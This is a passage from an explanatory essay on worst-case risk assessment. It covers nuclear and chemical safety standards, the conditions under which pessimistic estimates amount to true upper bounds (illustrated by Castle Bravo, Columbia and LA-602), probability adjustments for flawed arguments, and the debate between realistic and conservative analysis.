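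WASH-740 gave a conservative estimate of the damage but deliberately set no upper bound. It used pessimistic values where uncertainty was high, and noted that some kinds of weather, combined with other extremely bad conditions, could make the damage even worse.

The study also asked experts how likely such an accident was. The few who would give a number put the chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor-year, but the study said these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". At the most pessimistic of these rates, 100 reactors would have one such accident every thousand years. At 3,000 deaths per accident, that averages three deaths a year, which the study converted to a yearly risk of one in 50 million for each American. The risk of dying in a car accident was about one in 5,000.

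Both sides used the study in the hearings. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, argued that it showed why an insurance law was needed soon. Representative Chet Holifield, the only committee member to vote against the bill, used the worst case to argue that the government might have to pay several billion dollars. Congress passed the law that year with the $500 million limit, so the government and the insurers together would have covered about 8 percent of Brookhaven's highest damage figure.

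For almost a decade, reactor designers assumed that the containment would hold. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) quotes Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as recalling that on this assumption "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero". In 1966 experts recognised that molten fuel from the larger reactors then on order might breach the containment. After that, Weinberg wrote, people could no longer argue that the damage described in WASH-740 was impossible, only that it was very unlikely.

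### Five factors and a dose

The US Department of Energy is responsible for facilities that process plutonium and store radioactive waste. Their analysts calculate a worst case for a narrower purpose, which is to identify the safeguards that matter most to people outside the fence. The method comes from the Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014), known as DOE-STD-3009. Analysts begin with an *unmitigated analysis*, which estimates the release without most safeguards. They multiply five factors:

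source term = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor

The source term here is the amount of radioactive material that reaches the outside air in particles small enough to inhale. The definitions below follow the Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3014-96* (1996), a related standard.

| Factor | Meaning | Value in an unmitigated analysis |
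| --- | --- | --- |
| Material at risk | Amount that the accident could act on | The most that the facility stores and uses |
| Damage ratio | Share of it that the accident actually affects | 1, unless analysts can justify less |
| Airborne release fraction | Share of the affected material that becomes airborne | Bounding value from experiments |
| Respirable fraction | Share of the airborne material that people can inhale | Bounding value from experiments |
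| Leak path factor | Share that gets past filters and other barriers | 1 |

The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3009-2014 Requirements Table* (2015) lets analysts support their figure for the material at risk with evidence such as the size of the vessels or the largest inventory on record. The department's older guidance on *Dose Estimation* allows them to leave out material in strong containers only if they can show that the containers would withstand the accident. The containers may then become official safeguards.

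The two middle fractions depend on physics, such as how much powder a fall or a fire throws into the air. *DOE-HDBK-3010-94* (Mishima, 1994) compiles experimental data for them and acknowledges that other data might exist or appear later. A bounding value taken from these experiments may not hold in an accident whose conditions they didn't cover.

The leak path factor is 1 because analysts must assume that the building's filters don't work. The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3009-2014 Roll-out* (2015), a set of training slides, also rules out credit for ventilation, fire suppression, operators' efforts to stop the accident, and most administrative rules, such as restrictions on combustible material. Analysts may take credit for limits on the inventory, and for some items if an assessment shows that they would survive the accident.

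Leaving safeguards out of the calculation avoids a circular argument. If analysts assumed that the filters worked, the calculated dose outside the facility would be tiny, and the facility would seem to need no important safeguards, including the filters.

Analysts then convert the source term into a dose for an imaginary person at the site boundary. They assume weather unfavourable enough that the dose would be higher only 5 percent of the time. Worse weather is possible, so even an unmitigated dose isn't a strict upper bound.

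The dose determines whether the facility needs *safety-class* controls, the highest of the department's three grades of safeguard. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014* (2026) calls the threshold of 25 rem a "bright line". (A rem is a unit of radiation dose; Americans receive about 0.6 rem a year on average from all sources.) Between 5 and 25 rem, the operator should consider safety-class controls and explain any decision to omit them. One acceptable explanation is that the calculation already contains several pessimistic assumptions. If even the bounding accidents give less than 5 rem, the operator can decide without the detailed accident analysis that would otherwise be needed.

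### A spill of radioactive powder

Suppose a facility holds up to 20 kilograms of a radioactive powder and an accident spills all of it. Experiments give a bounding airborne release fraction of 0.002 and a respirable fraction of 0.3. In unfavourable weather, each gram that escapes in inhalable form gives the person at the boundary a dose of 5 rem. All these inputs are invented. The first column of numbers below shows the unmitigated analysis. The second adds a filter that stops 99.9 percent of the material, an efficiency taken from one of the department's own examples. The third uses inputs closer to what an analyst might expect in an ordinary accident.

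| | Unmitigated | With the filter | More realistic, with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material at risk (grams) | 20,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Damage ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Airborne release fraction | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Respirable fraction | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Leak path factor | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Source term (grams) | 12 | 0.012 | 0.0003 |
| Dose per gram released (rem) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
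| Dose at the boundary (rem) | 60 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |

The unmitigated dose of 60 rem is above 25 rem, so the facility needs a safety-class control. The filter is an obvious candidate because it would cut the dose to 0.06 rem, but the operator would have to show that it would work in the accident.

The operator could also keep less powder. Each kilogram contributes 3 rem, so a limit of 8 kilograms would reduce the unmitigated dose to 24 rem, just under the threshold. A limit of 1.5 kilograms would reduce it to 4.5 rem, low enough to skip the detailed analysis if no other accident at the facility gave a higher dose. The unmitigated analysis counts inventory limits but not filters, so an operator who wants a lower calculated dose has a reason to remove some of the hazard instead of adding equipment to control it.

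The unmitigated dose of 60 rem is 200,000 times the more realistic one. Ignoring the filter accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the other pessimistic inputs together account for the remaining factor of 200. The difference doesn't matter much for choosing safeguards, but anyone who read the 60 rem as a prediction would greatly overestimate the likely dose.

### Dikes and sprinklers at chemical sites

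The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a similar calculation from sites that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals. The *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) in the Code of Federal Regulations call for the greatest distance from the site at which a release could still reach an *endpoint*, which is a specified concentration for a toxic gas and a pressure wave of one pound per square inch for an explosion.

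For the worst case, the company starts with the largest amount in any single vessel or pipe. If it is a toxic gas, the company assumes all of it escapes within ten minutes. It assumes that a toxic liquid spills at once and spreads into a pool one centimetre deep, and that a flammable substance forms a cloud that explodes. It also assumes a wind of only 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, so a toxic cloud thins out slowly. A company can use milder conditions if local records show that the weather was never that bad in the previous three years.

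The rule allows the worst-case scenario to include *passive* mitigation that would survive the event and still work, but not *active* mitigation. Passive mitigation, such as a dike around a tank, works without human, mechanical or other energy input, while active mitigation, such as a sprinkler with a pump, needs such an input.

For example, 10 cubic metres of a toxic liquid would spread into a pool of 1,000 square metres at a depth of one centimetre. A dike that confines the spill to 50 square metres cuts the surface area by a factor of 20, and the rate of evaporation by roughly as much. The company can count this reduction if the event that breaks the tank would not also break the dike. It cannot count the effect of a water spray that absorbs the vapour in its worst-case calculation, however reliable the pump has been.

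The company must also analyse at least one *alternative scenario* for each toxic substance and one for flammable substances as a group. Each scenario must be more likely than the worst case but still reach an endpoint outside the site, unless no such accident exists. Typical examples are a split hose and an overfilled tank. The company may use the site's usual weather and may credit both kinds of mitigation, again only if they would survive the event. If a split hose leaks 10 kilograms of gas a minute and a water spray catches 80 percent of it, the company can calculate the distance to the endpoint using 2 kilograms a minute.

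The EPA uses the worst-case distance to help decide how strictly to regulate each process. To qualify for Program 1, the lightest set of requirements, a process must have a worst-case distance too short to reach any home, school, workplace or other public place. It must also have had no accident in the past five years that killed or injured anyone off the site or required environmental restoration there, and the company must have coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders. The EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed* notes that a company may have to run the calculation for every process. A company could move a process into Program 1 by adding a dike or using a smaller tank, but not by installing a better sprinkler.

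The EPA gives credit for a passive safeguard such as a dike if it would survive the accident, but the Department of Energy gives no credit even for passive filters in the building. This is probably because the Department's analysis is meant to determine which of those safeguards the facility needs, so it can't assume them from the start.

### What a finite inventory limits

All these calculations give a finite answer because the hazard is a stock of material. Even if every safeguard fails, a tank can't leak more than it holds, and a reactor can't release more fission products than it has built up. It is unclear whether AI failures have any comparable limit.

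This physical cap can be too high to be useful. If every fraction in the hypothetical powder spill were 1, all 20 kilograms would escape in inhalable form and the dose would be 100,000 rem. The figure of 60 rem is lower only because experiments suggest that little of the powder would become airborne and inhalable. The useful bound therefore depends on measurements as well as the size of the stock.

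Analysts also have to decide which of a site's hazardous material to count. The EPA's worst case covers one vessel, so an explosion that breaks two full tanks could release more. Both agencies accept administrative limits on how much a site may hold, but such limits work only while people obey them. The upper bound on a release is also higher for a larger plant. According to Wellock, when Brookhaven updated WASH-740 in the mid-1960s, the estimates got worse simply because reactors had grown and contained more fission products. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new figures as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of property damage.

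Limiting the release doesn't limit the harm to the same degree. In the worst case of WASH-740, estimated deaths from the same release ranged from zero to 3,400. The newer methods avoid much of this variation by calculating either the dose to one hypothetical person or a worst-case distance. The EPA does ask companies to count the people living in a circle with that distance as its radius, but a gas cloud would drift over only part of the circle, so the count isn't an estimate of casualties.

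The public often took WASH-740 as a forecast anyway. Time magazine judged that the study's example of 3,400 deaths had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any argument from the industry's critics. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in the 1970s, called it an "albatross around our necks".

During the 1960s update, the AEC tried to put the worst case in context by estimating its probability. One contractor, with very little operating data, could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. That limit would have allowed two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, based partly on judgment, put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

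## When a pessimistic assumption is an upper bound

The analysts behind WASH-740 called their damage estimate conservative and deliberately set no upper bound. Two decades later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, described the same study as having provided "an estimated upper bound" on the consequences of large accidents. The slip is easy to make, because an estimate built from pessimistic assumptions looks like something the truth can't exceed. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with four premises:

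1. *Completeness*: the model includes every accident path that matters.
2. *Direction*: each pessimistic assumption raises the estimate, or leaves it unchanged, in every scenario. In particular, no action that the analyst left out could make matters worse.
3. *Scale*: the model still holds at the size, speed or temperature of the accident in question.
4. *Inputs*: the numbers that the analyst calls bounding are at least as bad as the true ones.

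If all four hold and the arithmetic is right, the true value can't be higher than the estimate. If one fails, the estimate may still be above the true value, because pessimism elsewhere can make up for the error. To rely on this, the analyst has to know how much pessimism there is, and few analysts measure it.

### Completeness

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the yield its designers expected as 4 to 8 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. About 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, and the designers had not realised how much the rest, lithium-7, would contribute. Neutrons from the explosion turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses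 very energetically (The National Interest, *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People*). Planners had judged that they could run the tests without evacuating the nearby atolls, but fallout reached several of them and exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. It also killed a Japanese fisherman.

Leaving out the lithium-7 reaction in effect set its contribution to zero. Doing that to a filter or a repair crew raises the estimate of harm, but doing it to a source of energy lowers the estimate, and this can happen without anyone deciding on it. A safety factor of two would have covered the error if the designers had applied it to an estimate of 8 megatons, but not if they had applied it to 6.

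A reactor PRA has far more paths that analysts could miss. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a group of seven, including earlier critics and defenders of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, to review that study. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group. Lewis and colleagues concluded that no set of event trees can be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that the missing paths contribute little to the overall risk. They counted an omission as significant if including the missing path would at least double the estimated risk.

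The study's analysts had identified some paths and dropped them as too improbable. The probabilities of these paths can be roughly added up, and the reviewers saw no reason to doubt the study team's assurance that the total was small, though they hadn't verified it. For paths that nobody had thought of, the reviewers turned to the operating record. Commercial reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt. That record set an upper limit on the core melt frequency, and the study's estimate was less than a factor of 100 below it. If the study had missed important paths, some of their early stages should have begun to show up in ordinary operation. The only possible example was the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

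Some of the reviewers concluded that unknown paths could raise the risk by a small multiple at most. Frank von Hippel, another member, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a nuclear plant. The argument from near misses is probably the best support for completeness an analyst can get. But it requires a long record and accidents that give some warning beforehand, and the designers of Castle Bravo recognised no warning about lithium-7.

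### Direction

Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. The study had aimed at realism, but the reviewers found that many of its uncertain inputs reflected regulatory pessimism. It also gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry. On the optimistic side, it dealt inadequately with common-cause failures and might have missed some accident paths. The reviewers could not compare the sizes of these errors, and were sure only that the study had understated its uncertainty.

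Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* disputed this. Its analysts thought the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, but that it could be too low by a factor of nearly 4. So even people who considered the study very pessimistic did not treat its result as an upper bound.

The review also gives an example of how pessimistic errors can escape notice. The study team smoothed out sharp differences between release categories by adding to each category 10 percent of the probability of its neighbours. This raised the overall risk slightly. The reviewers called the procedure "plain wrong" and said there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the risk instead. If critics look mainly for optimism, nobody finds out how much pessimism an estimate contains, or how large an optimistic error that pessimism could offset.

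An analysis that mixes pessimistic and optimistic errors may not give an upper bound. Even an analysis that is pessimistic throughout can fail to give one if a mitigation can do harm, as with the venting at Grand Gulf or water injected onto an overheated core.

Suppose that 100 accidents damage the core in a hypothetical plant. In 10 of them, rising pressure will burst the containment unless the operators vent it. In the other 90, the containment would hold without venting, but the operators can't tell which situation they are in. Each time they open the vent, it has a 20 percent chance of sticking open and causing a large release. Otherwise the release is small.

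| What the operators do | Expected large releases per 100 accidents |
| --- | --- |
| Never vent | 10 |
| Always vent | 20 |
| Take the worse action every time | 28 |

An analyst who gives venting no credit assumes that it never happens and reports 10. If the plant's procedures require operators to vent every time, the true figure is 20. To get an upper bound, the analyst would have to assume the worse action in each accident: no venting in the 10 that need it and venting in the 90 that don't, which gives 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28.

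The claim that leaving out a safeguard does not understate the harm is easiest to defend for passive barriers. It is hard to think of a spill that a sound dike would make worse. The claim is harder to defend for operators, because they can both rescue a plant and damage it. The Reactor Safety Study found that human error was an important contributor to risk, but gave little credit for human ingenuity. For each action left out, an analyst can check whether it would increase the harm in any accident and, if so, add a branch to the event tree.

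### Scale

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank struck the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers used a formula called Crater to estimate the damage, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) later described.

Crater predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from the heat of re-entry, based on the size, density and speed of the debris and the strength of the tile. In tests with small pieces of debris, it predicted worse damage than actually occurred, so engineers classified it as conservative. The largest test pieces had a volume of 3 cubic inches, while the analysts estimated that the foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. The foam's diameter of 6 inches was three times the upper limit of the formula's validated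 range. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, the formula assumes that depth is proportional to diameter. Nobody had tested this assumption on such large pieces because nobody believed that debris of that size could hit the shuttle, so the analysts were using Crater outside the range in which it had been shown to be conservative.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result, partly because the formula ignores a denser layer at the bottom of each tile, and partly because Crater had overpredicted damage in the tests. Their second reason gets the logic of a bound backwards. A conservative tool is reassuring when it predicts shallow damage, but when it predicts that debris will go right through the tile, the true damage could be anywhere below that prediction, including deep enough to destroy the vehicle.

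The engineers used a similar formula for the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. This formula had been tested with small ice projectiles, and it predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. Only one of the foam's possible paths ended at the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate the panel at that angle. According to the board's findings, published by Spaceflight Now, the foam critically damaged the leading edge. Columbia broke up during re-entry and all seven astronauts died.

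The fatal damage was therefore outside the tiles that Crater covered, and Crater may even have overpredicted the damage to those tiles. The unadjusted result for the leading edge was a correct warning, but the engineers dismissed it because they assumed that ice was a pessimistic stand-in for foam. CAIB accepted that Crater gave conservative results within its tested range. That is a good reason to trust such a tool inside its range and to run new tests before using it outside that range.

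### Inputs

A bounding input is normally the worst value that fits what people know. Ord and colleagues give the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He allowed for uncertainty in his figures, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay keeps the Earth warm. The planet is about 4.5 billion years old, more than 100 times his upper figure.

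Ordinary shortages of data cause the same problem on a smaller scale. The Reactor Safety Study gave its core melt probability an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way. Lewis and colleagues were convinced that this was too small, but couldn't supply a better number. One difficulty was that the study's analysts sometimes had to apply failure rates from ordinary industrial service to equipment in the extreme conditions of a reactor accident. Science Applications, Inc. estimated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. If an analyst used the top of such a range as an upper bound in another calculation, that bound could easily be too low.

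Using several pessimistic inputs gives some protection against a mistake in one of them. In the powder spill described earlier, the unmitigated dose was 60 rem, assuming a supposed upper bound of 0.002 on the fraction of powder that becomes airborne. In a more ordinary accident, with 8,000 grams present, a quarter of it spilled and milder weather, the airborne fraction would have to reach 0.1, or 50 times the supposed bound, before the dose exceeded 60 rem, even with no filter. But in an accident where every other input is at its worst, any airborne fraction above 0.002 would push the dose above 60 rem.

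### A bound that seems to have held

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to set off runaway fusion in the atmosphere. He took the question to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled the episode in an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In 1946, the year after the first bomb test, three of the project's scientists summarised the calculations in a report, LA-602.

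The scientists compared the rates at which very hot air gains and loses energy. Nitrogen nuclei in the air can fuse and release energy, which heats the surrounding air, but the hot air also loses energy because its electrons give off radiation that escapes. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the scientists assumed that the nuclei reacted in almost every collision energetic enough to matter. They set the reaction's cross section, a measure of how likely it is, at about 16 times the highest value measured for reactions between nitrogen and neutrons. They assumed that each reaction released a large amount of energy, all of which stayed where it was produced. Their stated policy was to make the most dangerous assumption wherever there was uncertainty, so they also gave no credit for several physical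 effects that might have reduced the energy available from a bomb.

Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was thin at the highest temperatures, but reaching them would take bombs much larger than any then under consideration, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even if a bomb had the required volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, hot electrons in the air would lose additional energy to the escaping light, which would stop the reaction.

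LA-602 meets the direction condition unusually well. Any energy loss that the scientists left out could only have made ignition harder, and the atmosphere has no operators who might make mistakes. On inputs, they had a physical reason to think that their cross section was high, since it was based on the size of the nucleus. Completeness was less certain. They considered reactions with hydrogen in steam raised from the oceans and further reactions by the products of fusion, but they admitted a "distant" possibility that a more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. On scale, they had few measurements at the relevant temperatures. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but asked for more work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor.

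Later bombs, including Castle Bravo, did not ignite the atmosphere, but this is weaker evidence for the calculation than it seems, because if one had, nobody would be left to notice the error. The better reason for confidence is that the scientists compared a deliberately high estimate of the energy gains with losses derived from well-understood physics, and had a second mechanism to rely on where the margin was smallest.

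### Doubt about the argument itself

However carefully analysts check the four conditions, they may be mistaken about one of them. Ord and colleagues show how to include this possibility. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument for its improbability is sound. The disaster can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

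P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Suppose that this is 10⁻⁹, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that disaster would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it were. Then:

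P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. With the same two doubts, other reported figures give:

| Probability if the argument is sound | Probability after allowing for doubt | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | Almost none |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 times |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
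| 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 times |

Below about 10⁻⁶, more favourable assumptions or more detailed analysis hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No realistic amount of checking could make the chance of a mistake nearly that small.

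Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. These figures come from other kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide to how often the arguments in risk assessments are flawed, but they suggest that 1 in 1,000 is a fairly optimistic estimate.

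The probability of disaster given a flaw is harder to estimate. An analyst who treated it like an uncredited safeguard would set it to 1. The total would then be about 1 in 1,000, which is an upper bound if the estimated chance of a flaw is right, but using it would rule out almost any activity with catastrophic stakes. To justify a lower total, the analyst has to judge what would happen if the argument were wrong.

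The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, illustrates the difficulty. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. Physicists put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation, partly because stars and planets have survived billions of years of bombardment by natural particles. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a real gap in the argument. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. After correcting for this, they calculated a risk below 10⁻¹² per year. Ord and colleagues rightly take the episode as evidence that expert safety arguments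 contain flaws. It also suggests that disaster can remain very unlikely when an argument is flawed, because the conclusion still held after the correction.

For moderate probabilities, an error could just as well have made the reported risk too high as too low. But a reported 10⁻⁹ has almost no room below it and a great deal above, so allowing for error raises the estimate on average. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not rule out every act that nobody can prove safe, such as dropping a pencil. They see no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, and *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so. They also apply the formula to their own reasoning. If there were only a 10 percent chance that they were right to replace 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁶, the combined estimate would still be about 10⁻⁷.

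The most useful remedy for doubt about an argument is a second argument that does not depend on it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The risk from flawed arguments then falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, assuming the chance of disaster when both fail is still 1 in 1,000. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate, and separately that dense stars would not have survived if such black holes were stable and dangerous. The benefit of a second argument shrinks if both rely on the same mistaken theory.

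### New systems and accident-free operation

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply similar reasoning to systems that regulators have just approved. They mention Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX as reminders of how badly a careful assessment can be wrong. Suppose an assessor is at least 99 percent confident that a new aircraft type has a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flights. If that claim is wrong, the assessor is sure that the rate is no worse than once in a thousand. The probability of an accident on the next flight is then at most:

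0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The result of 10⁻⁵ is ten thousand times the claimed rate of 10⁻⁹. Lowering the claimed rate to 10⁻¹² would leave the result at 10⁻⁵, but raising confidence in the original claim from 99 to 99.9 percent would cut it to about 10⁻⁶.

Flights without an accident gradually increase that confidence. If the true failure rate were very high, an accident would probably have happened already, so the assessor can rule out the highest rates first. After *n* safe flights, the most worrying rate left is roughly 1 in *n*, which is high enough to matter but could still have produced no accidents so far. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who begins 80 percent confident in a rate of 10⁻⁵ needs about 1,000 safe flights before the upper bound falls to 10⁻⁴. By the same reasoning, it takes about 10,000 to get below 2 × 10⁻⁵. They recommend looking for near misses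 as well as accidents, and studying how often past safety claims in an industry have proved wrong.

A technology with little operating history lacks most of this evidence. The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study could at least look for missing accident paths in several hundred reactor-years of operation. A new industry has no such record, and no past safety claims to check for how often its analysts are wrong. It is also likely to move outside the range of its tests, as the designers of Castle Bravo did with a new fuel. Independent arguments and gradual deployment help even if the model is badly wrong, whereas more pessimism inside the model helps only if it is roughly right. But people can learn from gradual deployment only if they could survive the first accident.

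## The dispute over pessimistic and realistic assessment

Risk analysts disagree about whether to produce pessimistic estimates, even when those estimates are upper bounds. Advocates of realism think analysts should describe a risk as accurately as they can and leave caution to whoever makes the decision. Their opponents reply that nobody knows most of these risks well enough to be accurate, and that underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. Much of the argument took place in the 1980s, over chemicals that might cause cancer, but the nuclear industry has had a similar dispute.

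### Realistic analysis and cautious decisions

The NRC adopted its policy of realistic PRAs in 1995. Siu and colleagues explain that "realistic" here means analysts don't deliberately add pessimism to make up for uncertainty, though the decision-maker may choose to be cautious because of that uncertainty.

The Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave the reasoning in a 1991 letter. If analysts make conservative assumptions and regulators then use the results conservatively, the committee wrote, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered". Suppose analysts overstate a plant's risk tenfold to be safe, and regulators who don't know this set their limit at a tenth of the risk they would accept. To meet the limit, the plant's true risk must be at most a hundredth of what the regulators would accept, although nobody chose that margin.

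Pessimism also makes options harder to compare, which is the main reason *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments* (Aven, 2016) recommends avoiding it. Aven describes the usual argument for pessimism, which is that if a system meets a safety limit even with pessimistic inputs, this strongly supports the conclusion that the real risk meets it too. But this helps only with deciding whether a system meets a limit. To compare options, Aven wants analysts to give their best judgement of each probability, say how strong the knowledge behind it is, and test how far the conclusion changes if the judgement is wrong.

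Suppose two alarm systems each have an estimated failure probability of 1 in 100. One estimate comes from thousands of tests and the other from an engineer's opinion. Under Aven's approach, analysts report 1 in 100 for both and add a note that little evidence supports the second figure. A conservative analyst might enter 1 in 10 for the second alarm, which makes it look ten times as likely to fail even though the only known difference is that it has had less testing. The weakness of Aven's approach is that a busy official may compare the two figures without reading the note.

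Realistic assessment also requires evidence. Siu and colleagues trust nuclear PRAs partly because analysts have data on pumps, valves and human errors, and partly because inspections and studies of near misses have exposed faults in the models. But analysts doing the first PRAs had to rely on expert judgment for the frequencies of some initiating events. These estimates erred on the safe side, but it took years of operating statistics to show that they were too high.

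### Distorted priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) argued in *The Perils of Prudence* that pessimistic estimates can leave the public less safe. They were writing about chemicals that might cause cancer, for which the EPA aimed at a "plausible upper bound" on the risk. EPA analysts often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To find the highest individual risk, they imagined someone who spent a whole lifetime at the most polluted spot. When they had results from several kinds of laboratory animal, they used those from the most sensitive kind.

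Overestimating risks keeps them in the right order if every estimate is too high by the same factor, but can reverse the order if the factors differ. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and analysts overestimate A by a factor of 2 and B by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are competing pesticides, a regulator who bans B will push farmers towards A, the more dangerous one.

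Nichols and Zeckhauser expected poorly understood risks to get too much attention, because ignorance leaves more room for pessimism. Good records limit how far anyone can exaggerate road deaths. In the debate over air bags, people thought estimates were very far apart if they differed by a factor of two, whereas estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more.

They illustrated this with the EPA's 1985 decision to reduce the lead in gasoline. The agency estimated that the change might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease among middle-aged men. Critics objected that it could increase emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. Analysts had estimated the benzene risk from workers who breathed several hundred parts per million, then scaled it down to the few parts per billion in ordinary air and applied it to the whole population. For lead, they counted only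 effects that researchers had documented near existing exposure levels. Their estimate of deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data.

Even with this lopsided treatment, the benzene risk from service stations came out at fewer than four cancers a year, and the EPA went ahead. The case shows how pessimism could distort a decision, but not that it did. As evidence that it has distorted others, Nichols and Zeckhauser cite a review by John Morrall, who found that cancer rules tended to cost much more per life saved than safety rules. That fits their theory, but another possible explanation is that the public is willing to pay more to prevent cancer. They answer that officials should then openly give cancer deaths extra weight when comparing costs and benefits, without changing the estimated number of deaths.

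Adam Finkel, then a researcher at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, gave the fullest reply to critics of this kind in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (Finkel 1989). He conceded that some estimates are more pessimistic than others. Regulators might have to compare one estimate that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low with another that has a 1 in 10 chance, without knowing which is which. He added an objection that the critics had missed. If an agency always uses the animal study with the most alarming result, a company has no reason to pay for another study, since it could only raise the estimate. But Finkel doubted that switching to central estimates would put the risks in the right order, because when two risks are both very uncertain, analysts will often rank them wrongly whichever single number they pick for each.

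### Expected values

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted officials to use the expected value, or mean, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose scientists think there is a 90 percent chance that a chemical gives 1 person in 100,000 cancer and a 10 percent chance that it gives 1 in 10,000. The expected value is:

0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁵

This is about twice the most likely figure and a fifth of the upper one.

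Comparing upper bounds instead of expected risks can reverse a decision. For example, an official might have to choose which of two chemicals a person will be exposed to. The first has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The second is probably harmless, but there is a 5 percent chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. An official who compares upper bounds will choose the first. But the chance of getting cancer from the second is 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the risk from the first. A strong fear of cancer is a reason to choose the second, because the outcome is equally bad either way and only its probability differs.

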